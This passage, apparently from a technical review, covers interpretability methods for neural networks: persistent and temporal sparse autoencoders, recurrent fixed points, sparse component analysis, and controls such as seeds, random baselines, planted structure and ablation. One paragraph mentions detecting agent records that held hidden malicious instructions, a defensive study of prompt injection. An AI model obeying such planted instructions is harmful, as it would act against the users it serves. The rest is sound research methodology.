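A small intervention provides more direct evidence. The researchers placed words on a made-up graph and gave Gemma a random walk on it, so that the model could learn which words were neighbours from the text alone. They then replaced the last token's representation with that of another word on the graph. With the predictable code, the model's predictions changed to the new word's neighbours for four of nine words. This did not happen with any of the other codes.

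Training was also not always stable. In Llama, the novel code often replaced the predictable one entirely until the researchers changed how they enforced sparsity. At a deeper layer, the predictable code no longer dominated. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer useful for predicting the next token, in which case ordinary SAEs may work well there.

### Learning how long each feature lasts

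In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) first tested whether the entries of ordinary SAEs persist. They measured how far later activation vectors still pointed in an entry's direction after it became active, compared with their usual level. In natural documents, about 41% of the one-token value remained after 16 tokens, according to the fitted curves, compared with about 8% when sentences from different documents followed one another. Much of the persistence therefore depends on a text staying on one subject.

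Earlier activations added little information beyond the current vector. Using the previous token's SAE activations reduced the reconstruction error by only 0.4% to 0.9%.

*Persistent SAEs* give each dictionary entry a memory. If a_t is the entry's new activation at token t, its state is

h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t

The SAE reconstructs the activation vector from the states h. Each entry of h has its own learned λ between 0 and 0.999, and entries with a higher λ change more slowly. After a single activation, an entry halves every ln 0.5 / ln λ tokens, which is one token at λ = 0.5 and 6.6 tokens at λ = 0.9.

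*Temporal SAEs*, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2026, assign each entry a role in advance. According to Luo and colleagues, 20% of the entries form a high-level group, and an extra training term makes this group's activations similar on nearby tokens. The other 80% describe details. Luo and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups in how long their signals lasted. In Persistent SAEs, however, entries with a higher λ had longer-lasting signals.

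In another test, they joined one sentence each about biology, physics, business ethics and politics. They measured how similar two tokens' codes were when the tokens came from the same sentence and when they came from different ones. The difference was 0.57 for the slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's entries and 0.14 for the Temporal SAE's high-level group.

This result comes from a single text, and averaging accounts for some of the 0.57 gap between similarity within sentences and similarity across them. Before accumulation, the same slow entries had a gap of only 0.03. If the entries activated at random, with λ at 0.9 and 30 tokens per sentence, the states would still have an average similarity of about 0.42 within sentences and 0.05 across them, because neighbouring states share most of their history. The measured gap is larger than this random gap of about 0.37, but comparing it with zero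 exaggerates how much information the entries carry about the subject.

In a more informative control, Luo and colleagues averaged the activations of a standard SAE for Gemma-2-2B over time in the same way, then trained a simple classifier on these averages to identify the subject. Guessing at random would score 0.5.

| SAE | Variance explained | Score with 1% of entries | Score with all entries |
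|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no averaging | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Standard, λ = 0.9 throughout | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Standard, λ learned afterwards | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

(The two averaged versions use a retrained decoder. The last two rows use the slowest entries first, and the others use entries chosen at random.) Plain averaging identified the subject best when the classifier had all the entries, but it ruined the reconstruction. The Persistent SAE still reconstructs the activations, but collects most of the information about the subject in a few entries.

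It didn't reconstruct them better than a standard SAE. The next table gives the variance explained when the decoder uses every non-zero entry and when it uses only the 20 largest.

| SAE | Pythia-160M, all | Pythia-160M, 20 | Gemma-2-2B, all | Gemma-2-2B, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (BatchTopK) | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.729 | 0.717 |
| Temporal | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.702 | 0.681 |
| Persistent | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.725 | 0.689 |

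The memory also raises the number of non-zero states per token from about 20 to about 480–560. Most of these states are small leftovers from earlier tokens. Explanations written by a language model predicted the activations of slow entries less well than those of fast ones.

Luo and colleagues also trained Temporal Feature Analysis and found that it explained 62% of the variance on Gemma, compared with 73% for their own method. This conflicts with the near-equality that Lubana and colleagues report. The two teams used different training budgets, 0.5 billion and 1 billion tokens. Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion parameters at this dictionary size, so it may need more training.

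A high λ shows that an entry's state changes slowly, but not whether the entry follows a held state or drift, or whether the activity ever returns. It also doesn't mean that the SAE retains information for long. In one experiment, Gemma processed records of an AI agent's work, some of which included a document with hidden malicious instructions. A classifier using the slow entries could still identify these records up to 350 tokens later, while accuracy with the other codes fell towards chance. The highest λ among the slow entries the paper lists for Gemma is 0.918. At that value the state halves every eight tokens, so almost none of the original activation is left after 350 tokens. If these entries are typical, they must have become active again in the meantime, which means that Gemma's own activations still carried the information.

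### Fixed points in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, stability has an exact meaning, because the network applies the same rule at every step. A common form of the rule is

τ dh/dt = −h + F(W h + W_in u + b)

Here h is the network's state, u is the input, F is a simple nonlinear function, and τ sets how fast the state changes. With time steps of length τ, the rule becomes h_next = F(W h + W_in u + b). A *fixed point* is a state that the rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. Researchers find fixed points by searching numerically for states that the rule hardly changes.

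To see whether a fixed point is stable, one *linearises* the rule around it, replacing it with the best linear approximation. If δ is a small displacement from the fixed point, then

δ_next ≈ J δ

where J is the table of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. If all the eigenvalues of J are smaller than 1 in size, small displacements die out and the state is stable. If one is larger than 1, some displacements grow. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 gives a direction in which the network can, to this approximation, stay wherever it is put, which is useful for remembering a quantity.

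For a network with one unit and the rule h_next = tanh(2h), the fixed points are 0 and about ±0.96. The point at 0 is unstable because the derivative there is 2, and the other two are stable because the derivative there is 0.17. Starting from 0.1, the state goes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 and then settles at 0.96. Starting from 0.001, it takes seven steps to exceed 0.1. A check based only on speed would count these slow early steps as a held state, although the network is leaving an unstable point.

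*Dynamical motifs* extend this analysis to networks that perform several tasks. Laura Driscoll and colleagues trained one recurrent network on 15 tasks, such as remembering a stimulus or responding to it as fast as possible. According to The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, they mapped the fixed points and found sets of them, which they called motifs, that carried out particular computations. Tasks with similar requirements shared motifs. For example, two tasks that needed working memory used the same motif to store information.

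The researchers then deleted clusters of units, and each deletion harmed only the tasks that relied on the motifs those units supported. This is stronger evidence of a recurring computation than similar states alone, because it links the dynamics to particular parts of the network and shows that several tasks need those parts. A deletion can't show that a cluster produces the motif on its own, since the cluster might only supply an input that the motif needs.

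The Transmitter reports that networks with relevant training also reused their motifs when they learned a slightly different task, while networks without it struggled and reached varying solutions. The training tasks were laboratory-style and had known similarities, which makes shared motifs easier to recognise than in a model trained on general text.

### Components that are active only some of the time

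*Sparse component analysis*, which Zimnik and colleagues published in 2026 for recordings from brains, looks for such reused components without labels or fixed points. Musacchio, in *Sparse component analysis*, explains it as a change to principal component analysis (PCA). Both methods describe the activity X with a few factors Z, but the new one minimises

‖X − X̂‖² + λ₁‖Z‖₁ + λ₂‖VVᵀ − I‖²

X̂ is the reconstruction, and V is the table that converts the factors back into unit activity. The second term favours factors that are inactive most of the time. The third keeps their directions in V close to perpendicular, so the method doesn't split one process into several similar factors.

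Suppose two processes are never active together, so the state is (1, 0) during one and (0, 1) during the other. In each case the absolute values add up to 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), whose absolute values add up to 1.41. Both sets of axes reconstruct the state equally well, but the penalty is lower for the original axes, which keep the processes apart. PCA has no such penalty and often mixes them.

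If the processes always occur together, the penalty favours the wrong axes. The state (1, 1) has a penalty of 2, but a rotation turns it into (1.41, 0), which has a penalty of 1.41, so the method merges the two processes into one factor. The data must therefore contain moments when one process runs without the other. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* gives the same reason for using the method: many factors should be inactive at any moment, but they should be reused across conditions.

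Zimnik and colleagues also tested the method on an artificial recurrent network that obeyed the equation given above and performed several decision tasks. Its individual units were active during many stages of the tasks. Musacchio describes three of the recovered factors. One followed the relevant stimulus whichever input channel carried it, another followed the network's decision, and a third responded to the signal to act. This is a useful check because earlier work had led the researchers to expect reusable components in such a network. But the factors were judged by how well they matched the tasks, which can't show whether the network needs them.

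### Why depth is not time

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treat one token's vectors across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B as a path through time, although they note that transformers lack the built-in dynamics of recurrent networks.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so the same vector undergoes a different operation after layer 20 than after layer 10. A fixed point of one layer need not be a fixed point of the next, and after the last layer the state has no more steps in which to settle. A model that applied one block repeatedly would be much closer to a recurrent network. The state doesn't follow a single rule from token to token either, because each new vector depends on a new token and, through attention, on many earlier positions.

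The analogy can easily mislead, as one of the study's results shows. The researchers plotted each number in the residual stream against its rate of change from layer to layer. The curves made about 10.7 turns on average, compared with roughly zero when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers. But almost any value that goes up and down makes turns in such a plot, because the curve moves right while the value rises and left while it falls. Shuffling breaks up these turns whatever caused them. A better comparison would use random sequences with equally large changes and calculate the rates of change from those sequences.

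Fernando and Guitchounts also replaced the state at a chosen layer with points from a grid on a plane. When they did this in the middle layers, the path tended to return towards its original course, which they liken to the pull of a stable state. When they did it at the first layer, the path often ended far away. They tested one prompt, and each replacement discarded everything about the state that the plane doesn't capture.

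Linearisation describes how one layer responds to small changes in its input, so it doesn't require treating depth as time. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the exact matrix of derivatives, J, for every layer of three models. Multiplying a model's matrices together gives the effect of a small change in the first layer's input on the final vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the changes that remained after the last layer were concentrated in about seven of 4,096 directions.

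In an untrained copy of OLMo 3 7B, the effective number of surviving directions was about 326, and training reduced it to about 42. But much of the division into early, middle and late layers with different behaviour was already present before training. Someone who looked only at the trained model could have mistaken those divisions for learned stages of a computation.

The calculation passed only the last token's vector through each layer, so it left out attention to earlier tokens.

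### When the passage is the computation

The checks on the toy stream showed that its middle cluster isn't a state, but a network could still be repeating a computation there. For example, a network that counts words might produce the same climb by adding 1 at each step. It would repeat the operation without repeating any value. A switching dynamical system could group these steps because they all follow the same rule. Drift can have the same explanation, since a slow rise over a text could record the position in it.

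The linearised layers give another reason to keep passages. Suppose J is

| 0.5 | 5 |
|---|---|
| **0** | **0.5** |

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every displacement eventually dies out. But a displacement of (0, 1) first becomes (5, 0.5), about five times as long. This temporary growth is possible because the matrix is *non-normal*, meaning its eigenvectors are not perpendicular. In a calculation, Fernando and Guitchounts removed this property from Llama's layers while keeping the eigenvalues. The effective number of surviving directions rose from 7.1 to 45.4, whereas the same change made almost no difference in the untrained OLMo. The narrowing in the trained model therefore depends largely on non-normality, which eigenvalues alone don't describe.

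When Zimnik and colleagues applied sparse component analysis to brain recordings from monkeys turning a pedal by hand, one factor became active shortly before the movement ended. Musacchio points out that it could reflect preparing to stop, stopping itself or feedback from the arm. A method that kept only long, steady states would probably have discarded this factor.

Both examples are good reasons to give transitions their own class instead of forcing them into the nearest state or deleting them, though neither shows that transitions in language models carry out important operations. With a separate class, researchers can align transitions that share a start state and an end state, check whether they follow the same path on different inputs, and intervene partway through.

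In the one-unit network, if an experimenter lowers the state by 0.75 when it has climbed to 0.38, it becomes negative and settles at −0.96 instead of 0.96. Lowering it by the same amount after it has settled leaves it at 0.21, and it climbs back to 0.96. An experiment that changed only the settled state would miss the effect of intervening earlier.

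## How can a real recurring computation be told from an artefact of the method?

A group of neurons, vectors or texts can look convincing even if no shared computation produced it. The sample may have been unusual, the algorithm's starting point may have happened to produce the group, or the words in the text may explain the whole pattern. No single test checks for all of these, so the table lists several, ranging from tests that rule out simple accidents to tests that give evidence about what the network computes.

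| Test | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Held-out data | The pattern fits accidents of one sample |
| Repeated runs | The pattern depends on the random start or on which sample the researcher drew |
| Null controls | The text, the architecture or the method produces the pattern without any learning |
| Planted ground truth | The method misses or distorts structure that is there |
| Causal intervention | The network doesn't use the pattern |
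| Prediction on new inputs | The description of the pattern is wrong |

### Held-out data

A researcher can find the groups in one set of texts and check them on held-out texts, which played no part in the search. The two sets should come from different documents, because neighbouring tokens in one document are so alike that splitting them up would put near-copies in both sets.

The check matters most when the researcher has picked the best of many candidates. Suppose a dictionary has 2,000 entries, none of them related to possessive nouns. Over 500 independently chosen tokens, the best entry will still, by chance, have a correlation of about 0.15 with possessive nouns. Over 500 new tokens, the same entry's correlation will almost always be within 0.1 of zero.

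Passing a test on new texts is still only weak evidence of a real computation. Even shuffled versions of Shilov and colleagues' neuron groups passed the ablation tests on some new prompts. New texts also contain the same regularities as the old ones, so French sentences will keep falling into a "French" cluster whether or not the network performs any particular operation on French.

### Repeated runs

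Many of these methods start from random numbers, which are determined by a *seed*. Running the method again with a different seed shows how much of the result depended on those numbers.

If the method sorts items into groups, the *adjusted Rand index* (ARI), which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used to compare clusters with languages, can also compare two runs. Let S be the number of pairs of items that both runs put together, P₁ and P₂ the numbers that each run puts together, and N the number of all pairs. Then

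E = P₁P₂ / N

ARI = (S − E) / [(P₁ + P₂)/2 − E]

E is the overlap expected by chance for groups of the same sizes. Suppose one run sorts six texts into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another sorts them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Here P₁ = 6, P₂ = 7, S = 4 and N = 15, so E is 2.8 and the index is 0.32. Without the correction for chance, the score would be 0.67, because the two runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs.

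For dictionaries, researchers compare directions instead. *Mean maximum cosine similarity* (MMCS) takes each entry aᵢ in one dictionary, finds the most similar entry bⱼ in the other, and averages these best similarities:

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that several entries can have the same best match. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee a one-to-one correspondence. Unrelated dictionaries also score above zero, because the best match among many candidates will have some similarity by chance. For example, among 1,600 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.12.

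Bushnaq and colleagues used MMCS to compare their parameter decomposition with transcoders across seeds. Transcoders trained on *local error* learn to reproduce each layer's output, while those trained *end to end* only have to preserve the model's final output.

| Compared across seeds | MMCS |
|---|---|
| Transcoders, local error | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, local error | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, end to end | 0.44 |
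| Cross-layer transcoders, end to end | 0.35 |
| Weight pieces, output direction U | 0.48 |
| Weight pieces, input direction V | 0.52 |
| Weight pieces, U and V together | 0.28 |
| U or V alone, before training | 0.13 |
| U and V together, before training | 0.01 |

End-to-end training gives less agreement than training on local error, probably because many different dictionaries can preserve the final output. The weight pieces are also trained end to end, and they agree slightly better than the end-to-end transcoders. Their score of 0.28 for U and V together is roughly what we would expect from similarities near 0.5 for each, because the cosine between two pieces is the product of the cosines of their parts.

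Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these numbers, because they doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. A network can reach the same behaviour in many ways, which may be one reason networks learn so easily. There may likewise be many decompositions that are equally faithful to the network. They would like different seeds to give similar decompositions, but they care more about faithfulness.

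Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the entries of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. They did this once for the directions that determine when an entry becomes active and once for the directions it adds to the SAE's copy of the activation. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

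Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 entries each, shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs that penalise the sum of the activations were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of entries active. Barez and colleagues add that frequent entries with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot.

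An entry that appears in only one run isn't necessarily an artefact. One run might divide mentions of time by weekday and another by time of day, and both divisions could describe real differences in the activations. Neither dictionary would then be a list of the network's own parts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's entries as one useful way to divide up the activations.

Results also vary with the sample. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model reads A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to write D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times under each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

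The models appear to copy rare and common tokens in the same way, although circuits from different frequency bands contained different connections and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. Connections found for one band also helped with the others, and the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. When the researchers swapped internal states between bands, the states were interchangeable.

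Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits. The search removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal does too much damage. If two routes do the same job, it may drop either one, depending on small changes in the sample. Different circuits can therefore belong to the same mechanism, and a single circuit can also mix several mechanisms. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

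Agreement between runs can't rule out a bias that all the runs share. For example, principal component analysis gives the same directions every time it processes the same data, whether or not the network uses them.

### Null controls

A null control repeats the whole analysis where the claimed structure can't exist. Harrasse and colleagues did this by shuffling the sentences of a solution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It argues that interpretability methods can go wrong in the same way, and that researchers should test each finding against an explicit alternative explanation.

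The usual null for a trained network is a copy with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. Some copies had random numbers in every weight table, with the same mean and variance as the original. Others kept the trained tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. A language model described each of 100 entries per SAE, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens activated the entry.

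In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially in larger models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. This suggests that much of the score comes from the tokens themselves, since even a random network turns the same token into similar vectors each time, and an SAE can learn an entry for it.

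Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, made this objection. Entries that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe, and one commenter noted that all the randomised examples in the paper's appendix were of this type. Another comment quoted a control that Anthropic published in 2023. The researchers also found single-token entries in a one-layer model with random weights, but could make little sense of the other entries.

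Heap and colleagues' data fit this explanation. They measured how widely each entry's activations were spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. They claim only that a high average description score is not enough to show that SAEs learn more from a trained network than from a random one, not that SAEs learn nothing more.

Other measures separate trained from random networks more clearly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high description scores for SAEs on a random GPT-2, but the SAEs' entries did not recur across seeds. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for 175 features in a network's raw numbers, without an SAE. The search found none of them in random versions of a Qwen and a Gemma model, but found 11 in a random version of Mistral 7B.

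Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this mainly for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They reported that the random baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on four measures.

| Measure | Random baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Description score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
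| Identifying a concept from one entry | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baseline used for the 0.79 and 0.73 figures was only partly random. Its directions started at random, but training could move them as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A direction at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction the SAE has learned, so it can contain a good deal of learned structure.

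With completely fixed directions, variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The SAE still identified concepts as well as the trained SAE did, scoring 0.70 in one setting, but that test uses only the entries' activations, and the SAE could still learn when each entry should become active. Fixing the activation patterns instead lowered the identification score to 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

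*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones at controlling a circuit for completing names. It also notes that trained and random dictionaries both scored near 0.5 on editing facts in two other layers, so a tie there is uninformative. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict against SAEs.

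Random dictionaries can also help check individual claims. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to help detect what fine-tuning had changed in a model. One random dictionary also detected the change, so the paper does not count the detection as evidence about the SAE's entries.

When a result beats a null, the difference could come from anything the null lacks. A random network lacks everything that training produces, so a trained network's higher score could come from learned word meanings as easily as from the operation a researcher has in mind.

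### Planted ground truth

A method can also miss structure that is there. To measure this, researchers create data or a small network with a known structure and check how much of it the method recovers.

Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these three matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps exactly the same number of entries active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

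When some directions were much more common than others, as they probably are in real networks, TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three types recovered 7–9%. All four recovered almost exclusively the most frequent directions, yet each explained about 71% of the variance. A method can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the directions that produced them.

Researchers can also use planted structure to test the measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses an SAE with the true directions built in, which a sound measure should rate highly, and damaged SAEs with random or shuffled weights. Chanin concludes from this and other checks that researchers should stop using two of the measures in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs.

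Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. The circuit search then found circuits for the two rules that differed in both connections and function. This shows that the procedure can detect a real difference, which makes its negative result for rare and common tokens more credible.

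However, the researcher decides what form the planted structure takes. Korznikov and colleagues planted directions that became active independently of one another, but directions in real networks often don't. A method that succeeds on such data may still fail on a network that organises its computations differently.

### Causal intervention

Researchers can test whether a network uses a group of parts by ablating the group and comparing the effect with that of ablating a random group of the same size from the same layers. The result depends heavily on the value that replaces the ablated activations, as an example with two hypothetical neurons shows.

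| Neuron | Usual values | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 to 10 | 0, which never occurs | 9 | a value from 8 to 10 |
| B | −5 or 5 | 0, which never occurs | 0, which never occurs | −5 or 5 |

Later layers have learned to work with neuron A's usual output. Setting A to zero removes a constant background of about 9 as well as the small variations that carry information. The network may then fail because it has never been in such a state, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that A's information was essential. *Mean ablation* replaces a part's output with its average, which keeps the background. For B, replacing the output with its average is no better than setting it to zero.

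*Resampling* replaces the part's value with its value on another input, so the new value is always one that really occurs. The combination may still be new to the network, because the other parts keep their values for the original text. The result also depends on which other input is used, so one has to average over many. If B is 5 on both texts, for example, the replacement changes nothing. Makou and colleagues note that the choice between these methods can change which circuit a search finds.

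None of these replacement values solves the problem of *redundancy*. If two neurons can each produce the output alone, removing either one leaves it unchanged, as happened with most neurons in the group for words after "an". Only removing both shows that they matter. Parts can also cancel. If one part adds 3 to a number and another subtracts 3, removing either one changes the result, but removing both does not. Bushnaq and colleagues count both parts of such a pair as important.

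A researcher therefore has to test parts separately and together, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and forty neurons already have about a trillion subsets. *Adversarial ablation* searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most. It mainly tests whether a group of parts is sufficient to produce the output. If it is, removing any combination of the other parts should make little difference. However, a longer search usually finds a combination that changes the output more, as it did for Bushnaq and colleagues' weight pieces.

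The results of sufficiency tests also depend on which connections are kept. Makou and colleagues compared a test that kept only the circuit's connections with a looser one that kept every outgoing connection from any part where one of the circuit's connections begins. The looser test, which resembles common practice, raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Even a successful intervention may not confirm the description it was based on. The fact-editing test replaces some of the SAE's values for "Paris" with its values for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Dictionaries with fixed random directions scored around 0.6 on this test. The procedure learns which entries to swap, and with more than 70,000 to choose from, it can probably build a useful change from random directions.

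### Prediction on new inputs

A description of a computation should predict what the model will do on inputs the researcher has not yet examined. The researcher writes down the prediction before running the model. The most useful inputs are those for which rival descriptions predict different results.

For example, if a model copied rare and common tokens by different mechanisms, a circuit found on rare tokens should have an advantage on rare tokens. Makou and colleagues found no reliable advantage. Their test could have missed a small one, since accuracy had to differ by at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They also cite earlier work in which a well-known circuit for completing names failed systematically on some ordinary inputs, a problem that an average score can hide.

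A prediction can also be about the effect of editing the model. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote part of their small language model's weights by hand, using their account of how it predicts words for emotions. They present the result as a proof of concept that such an account allows predictable changes.

Different mechanisms can make the same predictions on every input anyone has tried. Correct predictions support a description of what the model does, but showing which parts do it also requires interventions.

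### How labels make a loose group look coherent

Most of these tests need a description of the group, but people and language models can find a theme in almost any list. They usually see the strongest examples, which tend to be more alike than the rest. If the instructions ask for a common function, they will probably name one. They may also choose a label, such as "punctuation marks", that is broad enough to fit many other groups.

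Scoring the label is of limited help, because a label can score well even when it is wrong for many of the texts that activate the entry. Korznikov and colleagues give a language model the label and 100 texts, half of which activate the entry, and use it to identify which ones do. If a label fits 60% of the activating texts and 5% of the others, it scores (0.60 + 0.95)/2, or 0.775. They describe entries that score above 0.7 as highly interpretable.

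Paulo and Belrose found high scores for entries that appeared in only one of two SAEs. One label, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865, although the entry's closest available partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A low score is also ambiguous because, as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out, it reflects both the quality of the explanation and how interpretable the entry is.

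Swapping the labels is a simple control. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predicting clinical trials, scored each entry on passages written for a different entry's label. SAE entries scored only 2–4%, as they should. Single neurons and random directions still scored 36–66% because they were active on almost any text, so their scores with the correct labels meant little.

It also helps to show the labeller random members of the cluster, take the contrasting texts from neighbouring clusters, and allow the answer "no common theme". A label that fits only the best examples is then less likely to succeed.

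### A checklist applied to one cluster

Suppose k-means on a model's layer 12 activations produces a cluster of 4,000 tokens. A language model reads the 20 tokens nearest the centre, with their surrounding text, and labels the cluster "converting units of measurement". The researcher then makes these checks, with invented results:

| Check | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Read 100 random members | 62 involve a conversion, 30 only mention a measurement, and 8 fit neither | The label fits the centre better than the whole cluster |
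| Assign tokens from new documents | The proportions are about the same | The mixture is not an accident of the sample |
| Repeat with ten seeds and samples | Nine runs produce a cluster with mostly the same members | The cluster is stable for this method |
| Repeat on a network with random weights | 55% of the members still group together, mostly at words such as "miles" and "km" | The words explain much of the cluster |
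| Apply the method to a small network trained to convert units | Conversions and mere mentions share a cluster | The method doesn't separate the operation from the topic |
| Find the eight neurons with the highest attributions on conversions, and resample them together | Median KL divergence of 1.2 on conversions and 0.04 on mentions, compared with 0.03 for random neurons on either | These neurons matter for conversions but not for the rest of the cluster |
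| Predict that they also matter for other units and in Spanish | They matter for miles to kilometres in both languages, but not for pounds to kilograms | The label "converting units" is too broad for the neurons |

The researcher can now claim that the model needs at least some of these eight neurons to convert miles to kilometres. To test whether the eight are also sufficient, they would keep them and remove many combinations of the other neurons in the same layers.
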